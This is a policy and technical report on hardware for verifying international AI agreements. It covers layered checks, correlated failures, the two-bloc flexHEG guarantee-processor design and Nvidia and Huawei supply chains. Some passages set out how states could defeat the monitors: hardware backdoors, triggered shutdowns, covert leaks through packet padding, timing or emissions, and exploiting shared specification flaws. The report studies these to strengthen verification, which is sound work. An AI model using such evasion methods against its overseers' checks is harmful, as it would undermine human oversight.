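# Supplier concentration and the limits of diversity in AI verification hardware

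## What the verification hardware is and what independence means

AI verification means checking whether governments and companies follow agreed rules on how they develop and use artificial intelligence. Most of the rules under discussion are hypothetical, such as a future treaty between the United States and China, and much of the equipment for checking them does not exist yet. Researchers have so far produced mainly proposals, many of which would surround the computers that train and run AI models with several different checks, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to get past the others.

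The idea works only if the checks fail independently. Several of them run on chips, and some stages of the chip supply chain have few companies. Devices sold under different brands may come from the same factory or start up with the same code. How much this matters depends on what the devices share and on the type of failure.

### The two roles and an example rule

The literature takes two terms from computer security. The Prover runs the AI hardware and must show that it follows the rules, and the Verifier checks the Prover's claims. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the Prover may be a company or a government, and the Verifier may be a government body or a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of Verifier. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects as a third party, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked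 each other directly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) adds that some agreements make a state both Prover and Verifier, so a government that wants a device in its rival's data centre has to expect one in its own.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through a treaty cap on the computation that anyone may use to train a model. Under Article VII of a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), states would accept continuous on-site checks of chip use at declared sites and would have to power off hardware wherever the checks could not give enough assurance.

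A Prover can break the cap by describing a forbidden run as something else, by fitting an undeclared run onto chips that the Verifier knows about, or by using chips that the Verifier doesn't know about. The usual defense against undeclared runs on known chips is compute accounting. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If the Verifier can confirm that permitted work took up 7 million of them, any violation must fit into the remaining 200,000. The method is only as reliable as the evidence for the 7 million, and much of that evidence would come from hardware.

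### Three kinds of hardware

Some of the hardware sits inside the accelerator, the chip that does the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software. Confidential Computing lets several parties put encrypted data into one computation, and only an agreed program on specified hardware can decrypt the data. A private key inside the chip allows it to sign statements about itself. This is called attestation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as cryptographically signed evidence of a component's identity, configuration and operating state. Together, these features could let an accelerator sign a certificate that a given model was produced from given code and data. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, though Baker and colleagues doubted in 2025 that current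 ones would hold up against a determined state. In typical secure boot, the chip's vendor decides which software is approved, so a Verifier who distrusts the vendor has to find a way to take over that authority.

A second option is a separate small chip, or a walled-off region of a larger one, that stores keys, signs statements and does little else. It is called a secure element, security processor or hardware security module, depending on its size and setting. Security experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues often wanted such a module in AI chips because a simple part is easier to secure. Nvidia's accelerators had a broader-purpose processor instead. One family of proposals, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to the accelerator, inside an enclosure that might destroy the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the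 accelerator's memory or control which other chips the accelerator can exchange data with. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Monitoring equipment watches accelerators from outside. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so a tap has to keep samples or process data on the spot. Analogue sensors record power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. If a cluster used more power than its declared work needs, its operator would have to explain why. Cameras with tamper-evident housings, like those nuclear inspectors use, show whether anyone has opened a server or carried chips away.

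A power meter is much simpler than an accelerator, so there is less inside it that two suppliers could have in common. But in the scheme of Baker and colleagues, trusted chips analyse the data that the taps and sensors collect, and also re-run samples of the Prover's declared work to see whether the results match. Even the simplest sensor therefore depends on a processor, and on the processor's designer and manufacturer.

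### Six layers, three of them electronic

Baker and colleagues sort these devices, along with methods that rely on people, into six layers. They define a layer as a set of similar mechanisms that could, if fully built, check compliance from end to end on its own.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Signed records from the accelerators | Electronics |
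| 2. Network taps | Copies of traffic between chips or servers | Electronics |
| 3. Analogue sensors | Power and other physical readings, plus re-run samples of work | Electronics |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | People |
| 5. Interviews | Staff who reveal violations under questioning | People |
| 6. National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, hacking | Mostly people |

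Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". The claim looks sound when comparing the electronic layers with the human ones, since a chip flaw would not stop a whistleblower from speaking. They argue that the human layers also make the electronic ones harder to defeat, because a state that wanted to slip a compromised design into a factory would need accomplices, each of whom might talk. They concede that the human layers could weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a data centre is doing.

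The claim of independence needs more care for the three electronic layers. The argument for it is that signed records, copied traffic and power readings are different kinds of evidence, so a trick that defeats one may not defeat the others. But the chips behind the three methods could still share suppliers or designs. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues point out that many mechanisms each depend on a whole stack, from software down to silicon, that involves untrusted companies. One of their remedies is for the Verifier to run the same computation on devices from different suppliers, which could expose a backdoor that activates in one of them, provided that the activation is uncoordinated.

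The condition matters because a Prover hiding an undeclared run on known chips must get past every layer that guards against it. If the three electronic layers have nothing in common, the Prover must defeat each one separately, but if the Prover can use one weakness to get past all three, only the human layers remain.

### What two devices can share

Reliability engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, in nuclear plants among other places. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, splits a shared failure into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed together. Looking for coupling factors, he writes, is the same as looking for similarities, and his list includes the same design, hardware, software and maintenance staff. For chips the similarities can sit at seven levels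 of what engineers call the hardware stack:

- Instruction set: this is the published list of commands that a processor obeys, such as x86, Arm or RISC-V, and because different companies can build quite different circuits for the same list, having it in common is a fairly weak link.
- Core lineage: when one processor's internal design descends from another's, flaws in the ancestor pass to the descendant unless someone finds and removes them.
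- Licensed blocks: chip companies buy ready-made pieces of circuit, for example a memory controller, from specialist firms, so competitors' chips can contain the same piece.
- Design software: the programs that turn a chip design into a manufacturable layout and check it, also known as EDA tools, could introduce or overlook the same error in every design that passes through them.
- Foundry: a foundry manufactures chips for other companies, and someone inside it could alter them after the designer's last check.
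- Memory: the chips that hold a model and its data while the accelerator works often come from another company, which may supply both devices.
- Firmware: this low-level code starts and runs the hardware, and two different chips can load the same code or accept updates from the same key holder.

The levels differ in how easy they are to repair. Firmware can often be updated, although the code that runs first is usually fixed at manufacture. A flaw in the circuits is generally permanent. In the worst case, Baker and colleagues estimate, replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Checking hardware before installation is also hard. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives sufficient assurance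 against a highly capable adversary. The survey includes attacks that cannot be repaired once the chip is in use, such as inserting malicious third-party blocks, making tiny changes to the chemical doping of the silicon, and swapping one piece of silicon for another inside the finished package.

### Flaws, backdoors and who trusts what

A device can be weakened by an accidental flaw or by a backdoor, which someone who designs or makes the device puts there on purpose. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives the ÆPIC Leak as an example of an accidental flaw. An error in a processor's built-in code left parts of a private register uncleared, so an attacker using only software could read secrets out of running programs and forge attestations. The survey also notes that nothing in the design of attestation prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from together producing valid signatures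 for a fake machine. This would not necessarily let them decrypt what genuine machines are already running, but they could get the fake machine accepted into a network. Either kind of weakness may go unnoticed for a long time. According to *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), vulnerabilities that enter before fabrication can remain undetected into deployment.

Accidental flaws spread through copied designs and code, whereas backdoors spread through access, and one person may have access to devices that have no circuit in common. Two chips with entirely separate designs may be close to independent in their design mistakes but still open to the same saboteur if one foundry makes both. Conversely, if two rival governments each build and guard their own chip around the same openly published core, neither could easily plant a backdoor in the other's chip, but an error in the core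 would be in both.

A side's trust in a device depends on its access to it. A unilaterally trusted device is trusted by only one side, usually the side that made it. A mutually trusted device is one that both sides accept as free of backdoors. The Prover fears that a tap or sensor might secretly steal model weights or sabotage the data centre, and the Verifier fears that it might report whatever the Prover wants. To earn trust from both, Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on one simple, open design, inspect it together, and then tear down and scan a random sample of finished devices. Cankaya and colleagues consider mutual trust in a single hardware component so difficult that they try to do without it. Another approach is to pair a security processor from each bloc so that the two check each other.

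If every party uses the same jointly developed design, a backdoor is harder to hide because everyone has inspected it. But the devices are also less independent, because any mistake that everyone missed is in every device on both sides.

### Concentration is not correlation

A market is concentrated when few suppliers make a kind of device, and two devices are correlated when the same failure shows up in both. Concentration is some evidence of correlation, but either can occur without the other. A market with only two suppliers is highly concentrated, but if they have nothing in common, a Verifier who buys one device from each gets a pair unlikely to share a failure. Devices from twenty suppliers can still be highly correlated if all the suppliers license the same security block. Going through the stack level by level is therefore a better way to judge correlation than counting companies.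 A narrow supply chain can also help verification, and Scher and Thiergart cite it as one reason why tracking AI chips is feasible.

Reliability engineers can express the correlation between two devices' failures as a number. Suppose each device fails with probability p, and some fraction of its failures comes from causes that would also strike the other device. Rausand calls this fraction the beta-factor, and this report calls it the shared fraction, β. It is also the probability that, if one device has failed, the cause was shared.

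The two devices can then fail together in two ways. A shared cause can strike, with probability βp. Or each can fail for its own separate reason, with probability (1−β)p each, and because these events are independent the probabilities multiply. Adding the two routes, and ignoring the tiny chance that both happen at once, gives

P(both fail) = βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared route contributes 0.001 to the probability of joint failure and the separate route contributes 0.009², or 0.000081, for a total of about 0.00108. Two fully independent devices would fail together with probability 0.01², or 0.0001, so a shared fraction of one tenth makes joint failure almost eleven times as likely.

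| Shared fraction β | Probability that both fail (p = 0.01) | Compared with full independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1× |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2× |
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 6× |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11× |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 50× |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 100× |

Even at β = 0.1, the shared cause accounts for more than nine tenths of the joint failures. Adding a third device with the same shared cause only lowers the probability of joint failure from 0.00108 to 0.00100, whereas keeping two devices and cutting β to 0.05 nearly halves it. In this model, spending money on making the second device different reduces joint failures much more than spending it on another copy.

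The model also has a weakness that matters to anyone choosing hardware for diversity. It holds p fixed, so lowering β automatically turns shared failures into separate ones, and Rausand notes that users often forget to correct for this. In practice p may change as well. A second design with fewer users and fewer researchers attacking it could have more undiscovered flaws than the first.

These values of p and β are illustrative and were not measured on security chips. For comparison, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, has a checklist of about forty questions that yields a β between 0.5% and 5% for logic units and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the parts that act on their signals. Those ranges describe equipment that fails through wear, overheating or bad maintenance, and do not account for someone trying to make it fail at a chosen moment.

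The formula handles backdoors badly because they are not random events. A backdoor's owner can leave it dormant through years of testing, so that p looks like zero, and then use it on every device that contains it at once. For those devices, the shared fraction is then effectively one. Much the same is true of an accidental flaw that one government has found and kept secret. The protection a second device adds against such an opponent depends on whether the party that can defeat the first device can also defeat the second, and failure rates don't measure that.

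## A security processor from each bloc, checking the other

Having two rivals build one device each makes it unlikely that the same party can defeat both. The fullest account of this idea is in the work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a set of proposals to seal an accelerator and a secure processor in one enclosure. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, developed the original concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, called for prototypes by the end of 2025. A three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder, followed in April 2025.

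### What the processor and the enclosure do

The overview volume, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes placing a small general-purpose computer, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it. This processor can read the data and instructions going in and out, and it encrypts and signs whatever leaves. To check a cap on training computation, each guarantee processor counts the operations that went into a result and attaches a signed receipt. If receipts from three accelerators show 2, 3 and 4 units of computation, the processors can add them up and certify that the model took fewer than 10 units, without revealing the exact figures.

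The secure enclosure stops people from physically bypassing the processor. When its sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign certificates. An optional, harsher response would blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip and ruin it. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

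*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains why a separate processor appeals to auditors. It can be far smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and its maker can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. It would still need significant computing power, roughly 1/192 of the capacity of Nvidia's Blackwell chip to re-check the work of one of that chip's 192 processing units.

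Within one country, a cloud company or a regulator could do much of this job. Petrie and colleagues doubt that rival powers could find a third party they would all trust with it, so the device has to take the third party's place. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) sets out what each party needs from the device. The chip's owner has to be sure that it will not expose or alter the owner's data, and that nobody can use it to stop the owner's work except under published rules. The governing authority has to be sure that the owner cannot run forbidden computations, even with covert help from a foreign state. If one bloc alone designs and makes the guarantee processor, the other has little reason to believe that it meets these requirements. The feasibility review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also notes that the architecture concentrates enforcement in a single processor,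 though it still favours the approach for high-assurance international verification.

### Three routes to a design both sides accept

The third volume, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes three ways rivals might come to trust the device.

Vetting an existing design looks cheapest and quickest, but commercial security modules come from companies that hurry products to market and plan for weaker opponents than governments. These companies also tend to build the security functions into a proprietary chip, which makes them hard for anyone else to copy. Non-profit open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid much of this, but someone could still have hidden a weakness in them too subtle for reviewers to notice. Aarne and Petrie recall the speculation that the US National Security Agency did this to two American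 cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

The rivals could instead design the device together from the beginning, with each side justifying every choice to the other. A saboteur would then have to invent a good reason for any odd choice. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need joint design most. Engineers can check a processor's logic against its specification after the fact, in some cases with mathematical proofs, but the study of physical defences is less mature. However, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that hardware mechanisms could require deep knowledge of existing chips, which states may not want to share with a rival, although some mechanisms could work without the accelerator's specifications. Scher and Thiergart thought that a whole data centre trusted by both sides might take years of collaboration.

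Aarne and Petrie offer the third route for countries that struggle to do either. Different countries supply overlapping parts of the device, so each can trust the device without trusting every part of it.

### Two chips, one specification

In the main example, each bloc designs and manufactures its own guarantee processor to a common specification. Everything passes through both processors. The device compares their outputs and locks if they don't match.

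Suppose a data centre in bloc A has used more computation than a treaty allows, and bloc A's processor contains a hidden routine that undercounts. Bloc B's processor gives the true count. The two certificates disagree, so the device issues neither. Bloc B doesn't have to find the hidden routine or even inspect bloc A's chip. Safety engineers use a similar technique, called lock-step, to catch random faults in processors.

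The comparison is now the most attractive target in the device. An intruder who could open the box might disconnect bloc B's processor and feed bloc A's output into both sides of the comparison. Aarne and Petrie therefore still require an enclosure that both sides trust, despite the redundant processors. They suggest using several nested enclosures, each designed and produced by a different bloc. An intruder from bloc A would know how to open bloc A's layer but would still have to break through bloc B's.

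The enclosures are probably the weakest part of the scheme at present. Petrie and Aarne judge that nation states can likely break the best current ones, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. An enclosure for AI chips also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat for an Nvidia B200, and with nested enclosures that heat has to cross more than one barrier. If either layer can destroy the chip when it senses an intrusion, a false alarm in either one could destroy it too.

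Aarne and Petrie describe a cheaper variant in which each bloc builds the enclosures for the other's chips. Bloc A has a strong incentive to make the enclosures in bloc B's data centres hard for bloc B to open. Bloc B may worry that bloc A built in a weak point, but bloc A can use it only if it can reach the enclosure, and bloc B controls the building.

They think the same exchange would probably fail for the guarantee processor. This processor can control what the AI chip may run, for example by requiring an operating licence that somebody has to renew. Bloc A could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict bloc B's chips in ways the agreement doesn't allow. Keeping bloc A's staff out of the building would help much less here, because the processor has to accept licences and updates from outside.

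For the two-processor design, Aarne and Petrie want only a few blocs, ideally two, whose members trust each other. If five blocs each insisted on their own processor, every device would need five, and a mismatch from any one would lock it.

The second processor also costs money. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip, though they give these figures as an example, not an estimate. That would add $1,500 to a $30,000 accelerator, or $6 billion across four million of them. Petrie and Aarne guess that a burden of 1–2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations demanded it and 20% with high-level political support. By these figures, the second processor would make the scheme cost more than regulation alone could justify.

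### False results, shutdowns and leaks

The two-processor design protects against some harms better than others. An attacker might want the device to certify something false, to stop the accelerator from working, or to get secret data out. The table shows the chance that an attacker could do each of these, assuming an independent 1% chance of controlling each processor. The last column is for a version with three processors that vote, which Petrie and Aarne also mention.

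| Harm | One processor | Two that must match | Three that vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| False result | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Shutdown | 1% | 2% | 0.03% |
| Leak, if each processor has its own way out | 1% | 2% | 3% |

An attacker must compromise both processors to produce a false result, so adding a second processor makes a false result a hundred times less likely. But an attacker who compromises either one can force a shutdown by making its output differ from the other's. The second processor therefore doubles the chance of a shutdown. Petrie and Aarne concede in a footnote that using processors from several manufacturers may make this kind of sabotage easier.

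Majority voting among three processors does not solve the problem when only two blocs supply them, because one bloc would supply two of the three and could outvote the other. Voting needs a third supplier that both blocs trust not to side with their rival, and the two-bloc design was meant for cases in which no such supplier exists.

The percentages apply to an outsider who has to break into both chips. Under a treaty, the most likely attacker is one of the two blocs, and each bloc controls its own processor from the start. Bloc A therefore only has to defeat bloc B's processor to fake a certificate, and the chance of that is 1% in the example, not 0.01%. In effect, each side relies on the chip it made. This is still a large improvement over a single chip made by the other side.

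The same reasoning makes the risk of shutdowns look worse. Bloc B's processor sits inside every accelerator in bloc A's data centres, and bloc B could build it to give a wrong answer when it receives a signal or on a set date. Isolating the data centre may not prevent this. Dalrymple wants flexHEG devices to work behind a one-way link that lets data in but not out, and to receive updated rules as often as every ten minutes. Such a link would block leaks, but a trigger could arrive with the updates. The guarantee processor also needs a reliable clock, so a backdoor could activate on a chosen day without a signal.

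Aarne and Petrie reject the exchange of guarantee processors because one bloc might use its chip to restrict the other's accelerators. The matching design carries a cruder version of this risk. Bloc B could halt the machines in bloc A's data centres, but could not make them follow different rules, because bloc A's processor would reject them. Bloc A could do the same to bloc B, which may deter both, unless one of them expects to gain more from a sudden shutdown than it would lose.

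The designers could also limit the harm by having the device stop issuing certificates after a mismatch but let the accelerator keep running. Bloc B could then no longer interrupt bloc A's work, but bloc A could cut off the Verifier's certificates whenever it liked by making its own processor disagree and blaming a fault. With only two processors, the mismatch alone would not show which one was wrong. This design therefore favours the Prover, while locking the device favours the Verifier.

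Whether a processor can leak information depends on what it knows and whether it has a way to send it out. Comparing the two processors' outputs blocks one way. Cankaya and colleagues describe how a sender can hide messages in the unused padding of network packets. If bloc B's processor tried this, its padding would differ from that of bloc A's processor, and the device would lock. This requires a specification that fixes every bit of the output.

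A malicious chip can also leak information in ways that bypass the comparison. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) assumes that such a chip may signal by radio, sound or light. If the device waits for both processors before it releases a packet, either one can also encode a message by slightly delaying packets. Releasing packets at fixed times would remove that signal, and Dalrymple wants the enclosure to generate ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to drown out emissions. Each of these measures has to work even if a government designed one of the chips to defeat it.

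Mavroudis and colleagues also built Myst, a cryptographic device made of 120 smart-card chips, to keep a secret on chips that nobody fully trusts. They point out that repeating a computation on several chips does not prevent leaks, because every chip then has the secret. In Myst, each chip holds only a share of the secret. To make a signing key, each chip picks a random number and computes a public value from it. It sends the other chips a fingerprint of that value and reveals the value only after all the fingerprints have arrived, so the last chip to answer cannot adjust its number to steer the result. The public values combine into one public key, and the full private key never exists in any one place.

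Two guarantee processors could share a signing key in this way, so a bloc that controlled one of them could neither steal the key nor sign a false certificate alone. But the method does not protect the model's weights, because each processor has to read the accelerator's data to check it and may see the weights unencrypted. Myst produced 77 signatures a second, which is plenty for certificates, but splitting the accelerator's data into shares would mean checking it without any processor seeing it whole, at the speed of the accelerator's connections. For an Nvidia H100, those reach 900 gigabytes a second.

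Leaks are also the harm that requires the fewest compromised devices. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking rules on AI development would mean compromising many chips, whereas stealing a powerful model might take only one. Under their inspection scheme, inspectors who thoroughly test one finished device in every thousand have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but a 0.1% chance of catching the sabotage if only one device is affected.

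### Errors that both chips reproduce

The comparison detects only differences, so it misses any error that both processors make in the same way. For example, if the common specification's method for counting operations misses some unusual type of calculation, two processors that follow it correctly will undercount by the same amount, and their certificates will match even though both are wrong.

Two rivals' chips that correctly followed a sabotaged encryption standard would both have its weakness, however different their circuits were. The danger grows because the specification has to define every bit. For instance, it must specify how the two chips arrive at the same random numbers, and a mistake there could make the keys of every device on both sides predictable.

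How much the processors share also depends on the version of the design. In the technical volume, processors from different manufacturers run the same instructions, so they also share any software errors. The version with one chip per bloc requires only that both chips meet the same specification, so each bloc could write its own code. Keeping that code independent would be hard. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working. Two teams that had to write each update separately, and get identical outputs every time, would be tempted to share code. The blocs might also save effort by starting from the same open core, in which case they would share its flaws.

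Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the safety of a group of k chips from different foundries with a short formula:

P(secure) = 1 − P(error)^k

For two chips that each have a 1% chance of error, the formula gives a 99.99% chance that they won't both fail. It assumes independent errors and so leaves out β, the fraction of errors the chips share. A β of 0.1 makes joint failure almost eleven times as likely. The paper's definition of a backdoor-tolerant system covers both honest mistakes and deliberate sabotage, which is the right standard here because a shared mistake can do as much damage as a planted weakness.

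### What rivals have a motive to do

The best argument for the design is that it does not need either bloc to be honest. Even if both governments put a backdoor in every processor they make, bloc A's backdoor helps it fake a certificate only if bloc B's processor gives the same false answer at the same moment, and bloc B gains nothing by arranging that. Mavroudis and colleagues argue more generally that their system can survive even if adversaries have compromised every chip, as long as the adversaries do not collude. Two governments that suspect each other of cheating on a treaty are unlikely to collude. The design also spares each side from having to prove that the other's chip is clean, which current inspection methods cannot do against a capable state.

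Pairing a security processor from each bloc seems to me the strongest available defence against deliberate backdoors meant to fake results, provided that the two supply chains are really separate. The argument relies on the two governments being unwilling to collude, but a bloc may not need the other's cooperation. Its spies might get into the other's chip factory or steal the key that signs the other's firmware. Aarne and Petrie would counter this with oversight of production, including staff from each major bloc on site, testing by someone other than the manufacturer, and random assignment of chips to testing facilities and customers.

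The argument is less reassuring for countries outside the two blocs. Aarne and Petrie say that such countries could trust the device if they trust the blocs not to collude. But the blocs, though rivals, may share an interest in being able to read other countries' data or switch off their accelerators.

The motive argument helps least with an accidental flaw that both processors contain, since nobody had to plant it. Suppose engineers in bloc A discover an error in the specification that lets some computation go uncounted. Bloc A can exploit the error at home immediately, because both processors in its data centres miscount in the same way. It could then quietly correct the error in the new processors it makes for bloc B's data centres. If bloc B later discovered the error and tried to exploit it on those devices, the two counts would differ and the device would lock. Only bloc A could then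 exploit the error, unless inspectors noticed that its newer processors behave differently from its older ones.

Bloc A might report the flaw instead, particularly if it feared that bloc B had already found it and was using it on older devices. To encourage such disclosure, Aarne and Petrie recommend giving independent researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, offering bug bounties, and regularly paying teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the production process. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in both chips would have to weigh the reward against the value of a secret way around the treaty.

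## Nvidia and Huawei accelerators compared level by level

The two blocs' supply chains are hardest to keep separate for accelerators, because these chips need the most advanced factories and the fastest memory, and few companies can supply either. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, accelerators both produce signed records and re-run samples of the Prover's work.

This section compares Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's AI chips, with Huawei, China's leading designer of them. Nvidia's current system is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 Vera host processors, which are general-purpose chips that prepare and assign work to the accelerators. In December, 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 of these racks a month.

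Huawei's current family is the Ascend 950. Its two versions use the same compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The 950PR reads a user's prompt, and the 950DT trains models and writes the answers. Huawei claimed in September that its 950 systems were in large-scale commercial use, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). The 950DT came later, and ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported in November that the first 950DT cluster had just begun work. The 1,000 or more large Ascend systems that Huawei had deployed by September contain an older chip, the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). An inspector in a Chinese data centre would therefore often find the 910C.

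| Level | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator architecture | Nvidia's own, programmed through CUDA | Huawei's own (DaVinci), programmed through CANN |
| Host processor | Vera: Arm instruction set, Nvidia's cores | Kunpeng: Arm instruction set, Huawei's cores |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China) |
| Lithography supplier | ASML (Netherlands), newest machines | Mostly ASML, older machines |
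| Memory | HBM4 from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | Huawei's HiZQ 2.0, maker undisclosed |
| Design software | American and German vendors | Undisclosed |
| Firmware and security | Nvidia's own, with secure boot, attestation and Confidential Computing | Huawei's own; Huawei has announced Confidential Computing |

The two companies' accelerator designs have little in common. In *Huawei’s Ascend 950 AI processor*, Peddie describes Huawei's DaVinci architecture as combining separate engines for matrices, vectors and scalars, with Huawei's own software to schedule them. Nvidia and Huawei overlap in the host processor's instruction set, the machines and software used to make the chips, and possibly the memory.

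### Who supplies what

Few companies supply each level, and one or two dominate most levels. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million. Nvidia's chips are also faster. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Nvidia's output would be 23 million and Huawei's 880,000, less than 4% as much.

Both companies need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the compute die and feed it data. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed in June 2026 that all three leading HBM makers would supply Vera Rubin. Nvidia has not published how the order is split, but the Korea Herald's *Huang confirms Vera Rubin in full production with Korean memory* gives industry estimates. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* tracks CXMT, the Chinese challenger in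 memory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at over 90%, a figure from 2023.

| Market | Leading suppliers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, by computing power | Nvidia 23 million H100-equivalents, Huawei 0.88 million | 2026 (estimate) |
| Advanced chip manufacturing | TSMC over 90% | 2023 |
| All foundry revenue | TSMC about 70%, SMIC about 5% | 2025 |
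| HBM4 for Vera Rubin | SK hynix 60–70%, Samsung 25–30%, Micron the rest | June 2026 (estimate) |
| All working memory (DRAM), by revenue | CXMT fourth, with 9.5% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, about three quarters together | 2024 |

A Verifier also cannot assume that each country uses only its own accelerators. CSIS cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips, weakened for export, have reached China through grey markets, so a Chinese Prover may run American accelerators.

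### Taiwanese dies and Korean memory in the Ascend 910

Until recently, even Huawei's own chips contained parts from companies outside mainland China. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to identify their makers, examined the 910C. By October 2025 it had found dies made by TSMC and an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK hynix in several samples, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

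A few samples can't show how many Ascends contain foreign parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the total, estimating that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls. TrendForce reports a lower figure of over 2 million, which CSIS got from industry sources. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so those chips needed roughly 2 million dies. Even on the lower estimate, TSMC's dies could have filled nearly every Ascend shipped in those two years. The true share must be smaller, since SMIC also made some dies and Huawei kept part of its stock for later, but nobody outside Huawei can say by how much.

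Official findings are more limited. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Sophgo to its trade blacklist. Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer whose orders at TSMC had reportedly produced a die matching one inside Huawei's 910B.

China obtained the memory more openly. Patel and colleagues estimate that it bought 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of those stacks. The United States announced its controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in that month.

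In 2025, a Verifier who bought a 910C and an Nvidia Blackwell chip for diversity would probably have got two chips made by the same foundry, possibly with memory from the same company. Their design errors would still have been largely separate. Sabotage at the factory is harder to judge. The same TSMC employee could in principle have altered both chips, but Huawei had bought its dies through front companies, so a saboteur targeting Huawei would first have had to find out which wafers were secretly for it.

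### What SMIC and CXMT supply now

The 950 relies more on Chinese suppliers. According to Epoch AI, SMIC makes its compute dies on a process called N+3, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin. TechInsights doubts that N+3 can do this job. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that the process was used in a Huawei phone chip, but its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that too few large dies would work.

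Huawei's design answers part of that objection. It shrank each die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. If defects fall evenly on a wafer, with D defects per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A that escape them all is roughly

share of good dies = e^(−D × A)

With D = 0.2, an illustrative value, 26% of the larger dies and 45% of the smaller ones would work. Huawei had the 950PR in mass production early in 2026, so SMIC's yield can't have been prohibitive, although a low yield would make each chip expensive. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity and that memory would limit Huawei's production instead.

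Memory is the part of Huawei's accelerators whose Chinese origin is least certain. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it's closer to the cheaper, slower memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the compute dies to be HBM. CXMT, a Chinese company, makes phone memory in quantity, so the 950PR may be almost entirely Chinese.

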